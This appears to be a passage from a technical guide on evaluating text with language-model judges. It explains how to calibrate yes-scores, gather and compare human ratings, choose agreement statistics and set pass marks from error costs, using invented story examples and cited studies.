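Evaluators often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it answers, which changes what the final token's probability means. The model computes that probability from all the preceding text, including its own explanation. If the explanation ends with "so the story is easy to follow", almost any model will continue with "yes", even if the case was doubtful at the start. The probability of "yes" then no longer reflects how likely the model was to write an explanation that led to "no".

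Suppose that a judge's explanations of an invented story favour "yes" in 70% of runs. After a favourable explanation the yes-score is 0.98, and after an unfavourable one it is 0.03. A single run therefore always looks nearly certain. Averaged over the explanations, the score is

(0.70 × 0.98) + (0.30 × 0.03) = 0.695

which expresses the doubt much better. An evaluator who wants both reasoning and a usable score can run the judge several times and average the results, or ask for the score first and the explanation afterwards. Geuter and colleagues combine the two when their model reasons: they average its answers from before and after the reasoning, then adjust the result separately from scores without reasoning. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* makes a related point, that token probabilities reflect confidence after the model has committed to an answer format.

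Scores close to 0 or 1 can still help rank answers. Gulati and Wunder had three models judge solutions to maths problems. Between 68% and 96% of the yes-scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, depending on the model and the problems. They measured ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In one test, this chance was 0.87 for the yes-scores but only 0.58 for the yes-or-no verdicts alone. Rounding the scores to two decimals would have erased many of the small differences behind that gap.

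### What the score measures

People often read two things into a yes-score besides the model's readiness to say "yes".

A model can give a high probability of "yes" to a story that is only just good enough, so the score doesn't reliably measure the degree of quality. For example, a plain story about a trip to the shops may get 0.99 for clarity because nothing in it could confuse anyone, while a far better story with an intricate plot gets 0.85. Both might be easy to follow, and the second might even be clearer for what it attempts.

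The other is the share of readers who would agree. If 60 of 100 readers find a story easy to follow, "yes" is the better guess, and a model that is good at predicting the majority's answer could reasonably give "yes" a probability of 0.95. Brom and Weigang point out that neither learning to predict the next token nor later training on people's preferences requires a model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right.

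A calibrated score can estimate either the probability that most readers would say "yes" or the share of readers who would, depending on how the evaluator makes the human labels. Suppose 60% of readers find each of ten stories clear. If each label is the majority's answer from a large group, all ten stories are labelled "yes", and their calibrated score is close to 1. If each label comes from one randomly chosen reader, about six of the ten are labelled "yes", and the calibrated score is close to 0.6. An evaluator who wants the score to predict the share of readers therefore needs individual answers or a record of how the votes split. Geuter and colleagues used four datasets with recorded vote splits in training.

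### Adjusting the score with a labelled sample

With a labelled sample, the evaluator can convert raw scores into ones that match the human answers. The simplest method, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, the temperature T. The evaluator converts a score s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides them by T, and converts the result back into a score. Log-odds are 0 at a score of 0.5, so a T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5 and a T below 1 pushes them away from it.

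Suppose the scores of the 200 invented stories fall into four groups:

| Invented example: score near | Stories | Humans call clear | Share | Score after scaling with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 81 | 81% | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 27 | 68% | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 54 | 10 | 19% | 0.19 |

The raw scores are overconfident at both ends. The lighthouse story's 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Halving the log-odds gives 0.69, which is odds of 2 to 1 and a score of 0.67. That is close to the 68% of stories in its group that humans call clear. The evaluator finds T by trying many values and keeping the one that makes the human labels most probable overall.

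Real judges can need a similar correction. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model trained to mark answers against a reference became almost perfectly calibrated with T = 1.75. Plaud and colleagues estimated T without seeing the probabilities, using one handicapped yes-no query per labelled example, and still got over 98% of the improvement that full access would have given.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the texts, and it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. With a pass mark of 0.5, the invented judge therefore makes the same 32 false passes and 12 false fails. With any other pass mark, verdicts can change. The lighthouse story passes a mark of 0.75 before scaling and fails it afterwards, so the evaluator has to choose the mark using the adjusted scores.

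The fixed point at 0.5 is also the method's main weakness, because some judges need scores moved from below 0.5 to above it. The hypothetical judge described earlier gave every clear story 0.40 and every unclear one 0.20. Its scores need to move up, but no temperature can raise 0.40 above 0.5.

Isotonic regression can make that correction. It replaces each score with the share of human yeses among texts with similar scores, while never giving a higher raw score a lower adjusted one. For that judge, it maps 0.40 to 1 and 0.20 to 0. Where the human labels would break this rule, it merges neighbouring groups. If humans call 7 of 10 stories clear at a score of 0.6 but only 6 of 10 at 0.7, all 20 stories get 0.65, and the adjusted scores no longer show which group the judge ranked higher.

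This flexibility requires more labels. In the table, only six stories have scores near 0.20, and changing one label would move their adjusted score from 0.33 to 0.50 or 0.17. The same change would barely affect temperature scaling, which estimates one number from all 200 stories. With either method, the evaluator should test the adjustment on labelled stories that were not used to fit it.

### What a judge's internal state adds

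These adjustments can use only what is already in the judge's output. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (November 2026) asked in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* whether the model contained more information than its output. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For each summary and quality, they averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, and rounded the result to a whole number. They then compared this score with the median of three expert ratings.

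On coherence, consistency and relevance, agreement with the experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance level. On fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The experts gave 86% of the summaries the top mark for fluency. Gemma matched their rating on only 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%, and where they differed, the models usually rated lower. One likely reason is that the summaries were entirely in lower case and the definition of fluency ruled out capitalisation errors. The experts used the same definition but apparently didn't mark summaries down for missing capitals.

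The models matched the experts better on the order of the items than on the scores themselves. Before rounding, their fluency ratings had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' (Kendall's tau of 0.25 and 0.30, where 1 means the same order). Recalibration can therefore correct much of the disagreement.

To look for information that the models' ratings did not show, Haldar and colleagues recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, just before each rating. They broke these down into simpler components and kept the few dozen that best separated good summaries from bad ones. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the expert rating from those components. They used 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing.

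Because the probe learned from expert ratings and the judge's own rating did not, comparing the two directly would be unfair. The researchers therefore also fitted the judge's output to the same expert ratings, once with isotonic regression and once with the probabilities of all five possible ratings:

| Agreement with experts on fluency | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own rating | −0.42 | −0.11 |
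| Rating after isotonic regression | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fit to all five rating probabilities | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Probe on internal state | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Fitting the five probabilities accounts for about 80% of the probe's gain for Gemma and 70% for Qwen. The rest comes from information about fluency that was in the activations but not in the output. The probes did about as well as a human expert, whose agreement with the median of the other two experts averaged 0.57.

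The probe beat the judge's own rating in seven of the eight combinations of model and quality, all except Gemma on consistency, though the gains on relevance were small enough to be due to chance. Outside fluency, isotonic regression reduced agreement in five of the six combinations, most of all for Qwen on relevance, where agreement fell from 0.52 to 0.30. An adjustment that improves scores on one criterion can therefore worsen them on another, so it needs to be checked on each criterion separately.

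A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the same information when it rates. Probes may also work only on the kind of text they were trained on. Gulati and Wunder trained six probes for correct answers on one set of maths problems and tested them on another. All six lost accuracy, and the plain yes-score ranked the answers better than five of them did. However, Gulati and Wunder also changed how they ran the models between the two sets. Someone using a probe to judge stories would also need access to the model's activations and probably far more labels than the 200 in the invented sample.

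## Collecting human ratings and comparing the judge with them

A judge's agreement with humans depends heavily on which humans the evaluator asks. SummEval, the collection of 1,600 news summaries, has ratings from three experts and from five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), who all had the same instructions. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one model's ratings with those of each group. Depending on the quality being rated, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

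Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. A better judge would not have closed the gap. As model size increased, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero, and the experts themselves predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the largest model did. Narayanan does not identify the cause or say which group was right. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores the second time.

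The wording of the criterion usually determines who should rate the stories. If the question is whether an adult who reads short stories for pleasure would want to finish the story, the raters should be adults who read for pleasure, because an editor would be answering a different question. An evaluator choosing stories for a magazine may well want an editor's ratings. Developers can label the stories themselves, which is quick, but high agreement between their labels and the judge's then shows only that the judge predicts the developers' taste.

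### Drawing the sample and collecting the ratings

The texts should come from the agents the judge will assess and from the same kind of assignment. A random sample may contain few failures or borderline cases, so the evaluator adds stories with scores near the likely pass mark. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models hold their position or give in when users attack it, used a sample of 152 responses spread across models and both outcomes.

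A sample with extra borderline texts understates how often the judge agrees with people across the whole batch, so the evaluator has to weight each group's result by its share of the batch. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 stories, and the judge scores 200 of them between 0.3 and 0.7. People label 100 of those and 100 of the other 800, and the judge agrees with them on 60 of the borderline stories and 90 of the others. Agreement in the sample is 75%, but the estimate for the whole batch is (200 × 0.60 + 800 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 84%.

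Before looking at any results, the evaluator sets aside part of the sample for a final check and uses the rest to reword the question, adjust the scores and choose the pass mark. If someone tries ten wordings on the same 100 stories and keeps the best, that wording will have done well partly by luck, and the evaluator can measure how much only by testing it on new stories. Stories on the same premise should go on the same side of the split. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept answers to the same request together when they split a collection in which four models had answered each request. If the evaluator changes the judge after seeing the final result, the next check needs fresh labels.

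At least three people should rate each text, working separately and without seeing the judge's answer, because seeing other people's answers can change ratings considerably. Narayanan notes that agreement among the SummEval experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's scores. The experts may have corrected some real mistakes, but the 0.71 doesn't measure how far independent readers agree.

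It is also wise to hide from raters which agent wrote a story. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. People who had read the overstated description thought more highly of the model, and the gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model they actually used, not on the description. The effect could be smaller for someone reading a finished story, since these participants were rating a tool they had used, but removing a name is easy.

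Raters need practice too. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) used model examples to train raters for a benchmark of factual answers, then ran a pilot of 350 tasks in which raters had to reach 80% accuracy. A pilot on clarity has no answer key, so it can't measure accuracy, but it is still worth running because it shows where raters understand the question differently.

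### Choosing a statistic

The invented judge of 200 stories gets quite different marks depending on what the evaluator wants to know:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Statistic | Invented judge |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the judge and the humans give the same answer? | Raw agreement | 78% |
| How far is that above chance? | Kappa | 0.52 |
| What share of the clear stories does the judge pass? | Sensitivity | 0.90 |
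| What share of the unclear stories does it fail? | Specificity | 0.60 |
| Do clearer stories get higher scores? | Spearman correlation of yes-scores with human labels | 0.52 |
| Does a score of 0.8 mean that humans say yes 80% of the time? | Calibration plot | Off by 0.13 on average |

To draw a calibration plot, the evaluator groups stories with similar scores and plots one point per group, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share that humans call clear on the vertical axis. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. The invented judge is overconfident, so its points lie below the diagonal at high scores and above it at low ones. Maia Polo and colleagues used ten groups of equal size. With 200 stories, each group would have 20, so changing one label would move that group's point by five percentage points.

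Correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so it can't justify a pass mark. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges of factual answers. Of these, 36 passed the first stage with a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 also had kappas with the human raters at least as high as the raters typically had with one another.

Raw agreement becomes misleading when nearly every text passes. Suppose the agent improves, and humans call 190 stories clear and 10 unclear in a later invented batch of 200. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it passes 171 of the clear stories and 4 of the unclear ones. Compare it with a judge that passes everything without reading:

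| Invented batch with 190 clear stories | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 88.5% | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Judge that passes everything | 95% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The useless judge has higher raw agreement than the original judge. Kappa shows that it is useless, but the original judge's kappa has also fallen, from 0.52 to 0.29, only because the mix of stories changed. Kappas from batches with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge better here, although the specificity of 0.60 is now based on ten stories, so one different label would change it by about 0.1. This small number is another reason to add likely failures to the sample.

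### When yes and no are both defensible

Much of the disagreement between raters arises because the question leaves something open to interpretation, though some comes from carelessness. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, a judge classified what happened to the model's original claim as one of four outcomes. On responses where two human coders agreed, the judge matched them 44.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the outcomes into two, keeping the claim or dropping it, so most of the mismatches were over finer distinctions.

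Before taking a vote, then, the evaluator should read the stories that divided the raters and check whether the question needs another rule.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a single rater can also find both answers reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. It arises when a text lacks context or a criterion has a vague boundary. Most studies still make the rater pick one answer (forced choice). The alternative is to have the rater mark every answer that could reasonably apply (a response set).

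Suppose ten people answer a yes-no question about a story. Three think only "yes" is defensible, three think only "no" is, and four could accept either. If all must choose one answer, the vote is seven to three for "yes" when those four pick "yes" and seven to three for "no" when they pick "no", even though everyone's opinions are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal which answers each rater would accept, however many raters there are, unless the instructions say what to do when both answers fit.

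This can distort the choice of judge. If human raters answer "yes" when in doubt and a judge answers "no", they will appear to disagree about stories for which they would give identical response sets. Another judge may look better just because it also answers "yes" when in doubt.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking eight commercial models for both forced choices and response sets on 11 rating tasks. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a model chose the negative answer on the fluency of a summary, the chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. For toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets as the standard, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human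 ones.

However, the researchers inferred the response sets in these experiments from existing forced choices instead of collecting them from human raters. They assumed various rates at which someone who said "no" would also have accepted "yes". The reversal is therefore evidence that forced choice can select the wrong judge, but we can't infer from it how often that happens. When the assumed rate was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the full split of forced choices worked almost as well as using response sets.

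The first recommendation is to explain in the instructions how to rate doubtful cases, or to add a "maybe" option. The evaluator can then decide whether a "maybe" counts as a pass or a fail for the task. A magazine might fail stories rated "maybe", while someone filtering out hopeless drafts would pass them.

If a third option isn't practical, the evaluator can collect response sets, in which raters mark every answer they accept, and record the share of raters who accept "yes" and the share who accept "no" for each story. In the invented example, both shares are 0.7. The evaluator calculates the same two shares for the judge from repeated runs, and the average squared difference between the judge's shares and the raters' measures the mismatch. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small part of the sample. In the experiments, about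 100 paired ratings recovered most of the benefit.

### Majority label or share of raters

A majority label from nine raters is the same whether the vote was 5 to 4 or 9 to 0, but judges do much better on texts where the raters were unanimous. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation and were unanimous about a quarter of the time. A yes-no judge's agreement with them was 0.93 on those turns and lower where they were split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern and also finds that models disagree more with one another on texts that divide people. Reporting agreement separately for unanimous and divided texts is therefore useful, because a judge's error is much more serious when all the raters agreed.

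Majority labels from small groups are also unstable. If 60% of all readers would call a story clear, three randomly chosen readers will still produce a majority "no" 35% of the time. The share of raters saying "yes" shows how divided the raters were, though with three raters it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A majority label is suitable for calculating sensitivity and specificity, which require a yes or no for each text. The share is better for a criterion such as engagement, where a story that delights half its readers differs from one that everybody finds tolerable.

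Models are not good at predicting these splits. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of people would give a positive label to texts that several people had already labelled. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. One measure used the variance of the human answers, p(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. The variance is 0.25 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, so a good predictor gives high values to the texts that divided people. Because shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, the researchers also measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares.

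On texts with closely divided votes, models trained to reason on problems with one right answer were closer to the real split than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped. The models were from the DeepSeek-R1 generation, so the sizes of these effects may have changed. In 95% of comparisons, asking a model directly what percentage of people would say yes predicted the variance in human votes better than sampling its own answer repeatedly, so the share of yeses over many runs is a poor estimate of the share of readers who would say yes.

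*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that models generally struggle with human disagreement. But models can still help find difficult texts. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human raters disagreed about the accuracy of 27% of the answers on which two model judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. An evaluator could use disagreement between two judges to choose which stories to send to human raters, even if neither judge can predict how the raters will vote. This needs to be tested on stories first, because riddles have better and worse answers in a way that style does not.

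### Agreement among humans as a benchmark

The invented judge's kappa of 0.52 would be disappointing if two human readers reached 0.80 with each other, as Han and colleagues' raters did on factual answers. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that, in subjective domains, earlier research consistently finds that good judges agree with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with each other. Two more recent studies show how an unfair comparison can produce that result.

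The usual mistake is to compare the judge with the average of several raters, but each rater with only one other rater. An average is easier to match because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with answers in eight Indian languages. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the human raters correlated with one another at 0.474. The judges correlated with single raters at 0.418 but with the average of three raters at 0.519, so the mismatched comparison would have made them look better than the human raters.

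One fair way to compare the judge with human raters is to hold out one rater at a time and score both that rater and the judge against the remaining raters. Another is to compare the judge and each rater with individual raters. By that method, Mukherjee and colleagues' judges reached 88% of the human level on the checkable criterion, but only 58% on whether the language sounded acceptable and 66% on whether the answer contained made-up content. On the last two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as the humans did. Agreement between several judges therefore can't replace human labels.

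He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found the same problem in studies of software writing. Six people had rated how well the short notes programmers attach to their changes explained the reason for each change. GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.75, below the 0.78 that a held-out rater reached against the median of the others. GPT-4 had seemed to do better than the raters because their agreement with one another was 0.69.

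Looking only at disputed texts also distorts the comparison, because the evaluator has selected texts on which these particular raters disagree. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to beat the human benchmark by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place, that person appeared to beat it by a similar margin. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons that used a full set of texts.

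Even a fair comparison with human raters means little when the raters barely agree with each other. If they answered by tossing coins, a judge that did the same would agree with them as well as they agree with each other. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical test that illustrates the problem. It takes at least three human answers per text, replaces one with the judge's answer and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. In the standard setting, disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, may grow by at most 10%. The judge passes if the increase stays within that limit in at least 95% of random resamplings of the texts and answers.

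Suppose three raters have an alpha of 0.50. The test allows alpha to fall to 0.45 when the judge replaces one of them. If the judge answers at random, only the two remaining humans really agree with each other, so alpha drops to about 0.17 and the judge fails. But if the humans' alpha is 0.05, a random judge lowers it only to about 0.02. The allowed drop is almost 0.10, so with enough texts the random judge passes. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the pairings of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. A pass means that the judge can replace one of several raters, but not necessarily all of them.

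The human benchmark is often unreliable. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, two people had a kappa of 0.395 on 30 responses, and the judge's kappas with them were 0.405 to 0.469. The researchers attribute most of the error to ambiguous labels rather than the judge. That may be right, but a kappa from 30 items typically has a standard error above 0.15, so the judge could be as good as a person or considerably worse. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge's kappa on the four outcomes was 0.52, almost equal to the 0.54 between the coders, but the judge matched fewer than half of the answers on which both coders agreed. The judge's kappa came from 320 responses and the other two figures from only the 100 that both people had coded, which may explain part of the contrast.

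### Consistent judges that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small models that run on a local computer. Nine people and both models scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
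| Correlation with human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Correlation on writing tasks | 0.156 | 0.132 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama was the more consistent judge but the worse one. Almost any model is consistent at a temperature of 0, so the first row is weak evidence of quality. The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so unreliable human ratings are unlikely to explain Llama's worse performance.

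That last figure is surprisingly high for general quality on a 100-point scale, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2 and were often only a line long. The study therefore doesn't show how a strong judge would handle a good 900-word story, but it does show that repeatability proves little. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) compare a judge with people only after its ratings have proved stable under typos, extra line breaks and synonyms.

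### Modelling the gap between judge and humans

If a judge's errors follow a pattern, the evaluator can estimate the pattern and correct for it. Bridge, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues developed, assumes that human and model ratings both reflect an underlying human preference, which the model's rating stretches or shifts according to features of the text, such as its length. For a yes-no question, the correction is:

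log-odds of a human yes = (L − g × x) / b − a

Here L is the log-odds of the judge's yes-score, x is a feature of the text, and the method estimates a, b and g from human labels. The number b works like the temperature in temperature scaling. The number a shifts all the scores up or down, so this correction can move a score across 0.5, which temperature scaling can't do. A negative g means humans value the feature more than the judge does.

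The invented lighthouse story has a score of 0.80, or log-odds of 1.39. If b = 2 and a = 0.3, its corrected log-odds are 1.39 / 2 − 0.3 = 0.39, which is a score of 0.60. If also g = −0.4 for length and the story is one standard deviation longer than average (x = 1), the corrected log-odds become (1.39 + 0.4) / 2 − 0.3 = 0.59, and the score rises to 0.64.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two datasets, one containing responses that people had rated on a five-level scale and the other containing pairs of chatbot answers. With 20 to 320 human labels and no text features, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration and the predicted probabilities of the human ratings. Ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also helped, but Bridge did at least as well. Most of the gain came without text features, so an evaluator with few labels can leave them out.

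The features are more useful for finding where judges and people differ. On both collections, all six judges gave longer responses less credit than humans did, which contradicts the common finding that judges favour length. On the chatbot answers, all six also undervalued creativity and engagement and overvalued bold text. The judges were not told to value creativity, and a language model produced the creativity scores, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test of engagement. The estimates are also associations, so they don't show that making a story longer would please readers. When the researchers looked at technical questions separately, they found no significant gaps, although the smaller sample made gaps harder to detect.

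## Setting the pass mark

With a pass mark of 0.5, a story gets whichever verdict the judge assigns the higher probability. That makes 0.5 a natural default, but the best mark depends on how the verdicts will be used. A magazine that prints everything the judge passes may want a higher mark, while someone who only wants to discard hopeless drafts can use a lower one.

The choice of pass mark has a large effect on pass rates. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital work, counts an attempt as a pass if its overall score is at least 85%. Of 1,463 attempts by 19 combinations of agent and model, 31.72% passed. With a pass mark of 75%, 53.86% would have passed, and with 95%, only 7.38%. The ranking of the 19 combinations changed noticeably only at 95%.

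Suppose the evaluator has corrected the scores of the 200 invented stories with a method like Bridge, which can also change the order of the stories. With a pass mark of 0.5, the judge passes the same numbers of clear and unclear stories as before. With a pass mark of 0.8, it passes fewer of each.

| Invented example | Pass mark 0.5 | Pass mark 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear stories passed, of 120 | 108 | 90 |
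| Unclear stories passed, of 80 | 32 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy (agreement with the human labels) | 78% | 79% |
| Share of passed stories that are clear | 77% | 88% |

With the higher mark, the judge fails 38 more stories. Of these, 20 are unclear and 18 are clear, so it makes 20 fewer false passes and 18 more false fails. Accuracy hardly changes, so an evaluator who cares more about one of the two errors can't use it to choose between the marks.

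The mark also affects comparisons between judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that comparing two judges at their default marks means comparing "two arbitrary points on two different curves". Suppose a rival judge has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.80 at its default mark. It is a better choice for keeping out unclear stories than the invented judge at 0.5, but a worse one than the invented judge at 0.8, which has the same sensitivity and a higher specificity.

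### Weighing the two kinds of error

If the scores are calibrated, the evaluator can calculate the best mark from the costs of the two errors. Call the cost of a false pass C_fp and the cost of a false fail C_fn. For a story with score s, the chance that humans would call it unclear is 1 − s, so passing it has an expected cost of (1 − s) × C_fp. Failing it has an expected cost of s × C_fn. Passing is at least as cheap when

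(1 − s) × C_fp ≤ s × C_fn

which rearranges to

s ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The mark depends only on how bad a false pass is relative to a false fail. If the two are equally bad, the mark is 0.5, so anyone who keeps that default is in effect assuming that they are. If a false pass is three times as bad, the mark is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

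In the invented example, if a false pass is three times as bad as a false fail, the weighted error total is (32 × 3) + 12 = 108 at a mark of 0.5 and (12 × 3) + 30 = 66 at 0.8, so the higher mark is better. If a false fail is three times as bad instead, the totals are 68 and 102, and the lower mark is better.

The evaluator has to estimate how bad each kind of error is, but a rough estimate is often enough. A false pass might waste an editor's afternoon, while a false fail might only mean that the agent has to write another story. If the evaluator believes a false pass is two to four times as bad as a false fail, the pass mark is between 0.67 and 0.80.

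### Choosing the mark on labelled data

The cost rule gives the wrong pass mark if the scores aren't calibrated. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes two remedies: recalibrating the scores and keeping the rule, or choosing the mark by testing candidates on labelled data.

Brom and Weigang measured how much harm poor calibration can do when software either acts on a decision model's answer or sends the case to a person for review. They counted each review as a loss of 1. When a wrong action counted as a loss of 10, the corresponding formula set the mark at 0.9. For Jev, whose probabilities were close to calibrated, this mark gave an average loss of 0.248 per case. The mark that had given the lowest loss on labelled data gave almost the same result, 0.234. For a version of Laya, a rival model with poorer calibration, the formula's mark gave an average loss of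 0.99 before temperature scaling and 0.79 after it. When a wrong action counted as a loss of 100, Laya's average loss was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after it.

Essay quality is more subjective. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1000. The models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their averages differed by up to 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays.

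Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate how much too low the model's scores were on average, and added that amount to each of the model's scores. This has the same effect as lowering the pass mark. False fails dropped to 10% of the essays, but false passes rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the verdicts were still wrong. Moving the pass mark can't correct mistakes in how the model ranked the essays. Some of the remaining errors may also come from the human scores, since each essay had only one set.

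To find a mark by trial, the evaluator counts the false passes and false fails at each possible mark, multiplies each count by the loss from that kind of error, and keeps the mark with the lowest total. That mark may have done well partly by chance, so the evaluator tests it on the labelled texts set aside for the final check. The risk is greatest when one kind of error is rare and causes a very large loss. Brom and Weigang set the loss from a wrong action at 100 times that of a review. For one model, a mark fitted on labelled data gave an average loss of 0.90 per case on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula's mark, because the fitted mark had depended on only a handful of errors. When there are few labels and the losses are very unequal, it may therefore be safer to recalibrate and use the formula.

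LinkedIn uses the trial method in a large labelling system. According to *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), the system decides whether a member's profile supports a qualification, such as holding a nursing licence. A model trained for the task reads the profile and one qualification, and the system calculates a yes-score. LinkedIn's engineers don't assume that this score is calibrated, and they choose the mark in three steps:

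1. They tune it on validation data, which lets them trade wrongly accepted qualifications against missed ones without retraining the model.
2. They count false passes and false fails at the chosen mark, using the profiles of members who were not in the training data.
3. They store the mark together with the prompt, the model version and the answer tokens as a single unit, so that nobody can change the prompt without retraining and checking again.

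Whether a profile supports a nursing licence is much closer to a question of fact than whether a story is clear, but someone evaluating stories can follow the same steps.

Some evaluators would rather set a target, such as at least 95% of passed stories being clear, than estimate the harm from each kind of error. Choosing the lowest mark that reaches 95% in the labelled sample is an unreliable way to meet that target. The search stops as soon as the estimate reaches the target, and at that point the true share is about as likely to be below the target as above it. Brom and Weigang tested this method with a similar target, the share of correct answers among those a model decided alone. In 147 of 190 evaluations, the chosen mark missed the target on more than 5% of repeated draws of the labelled sample. In one set of tests, wherever the target was hard enough to matter, the method missed it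 on 39% to 53% of draws.

A safer method requires the lower confidence limit, rather than the estimate, to reach the target. With one such procedure, Learn then Test, the guarantee held in all 190 evaluations. But this method needs more labels. Even if every passed text in the sample is good, the evaluator needs about 60 of them for the lower limit to reach 95%, and about 300 for it to reach 99%. In the invented example, 90 of the 102 stories that pass at 0.8 are clear (88%), but the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 82%.

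### Sending doubtful stories to people

The evaluator can also set two marks and have people read the stories that score between them. Suppose the judge passes the invented stories that score at least 0.8, fails those below 0.5 and leaves the 38 in between to human raters. It then decides 162 stories alone and makes 12 false passes and 12 false fails, so its accuracy on them is 85%. If one false pass is as bad as three false fails, these errors are equivalent to 48 false fails, compared with 66 when the judge decides every story at a mark of 0.8. The reduction of 18 justifies the 38 human readings if avoiding one false fail is worth more than about two readings.

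The cost rule extends to this case. If a human reading costs C_r, the judge should pass a story without one when (1 − s) × C_fp is less than C_r, and fail it without one when s × C_fn is less than C_r. If a false pass costs 3, a false fail costs 1 and a human reading costs 0.3, the judge passes stories that score above 0.9, fails those that score below 0.3 and leaves the rest to people.

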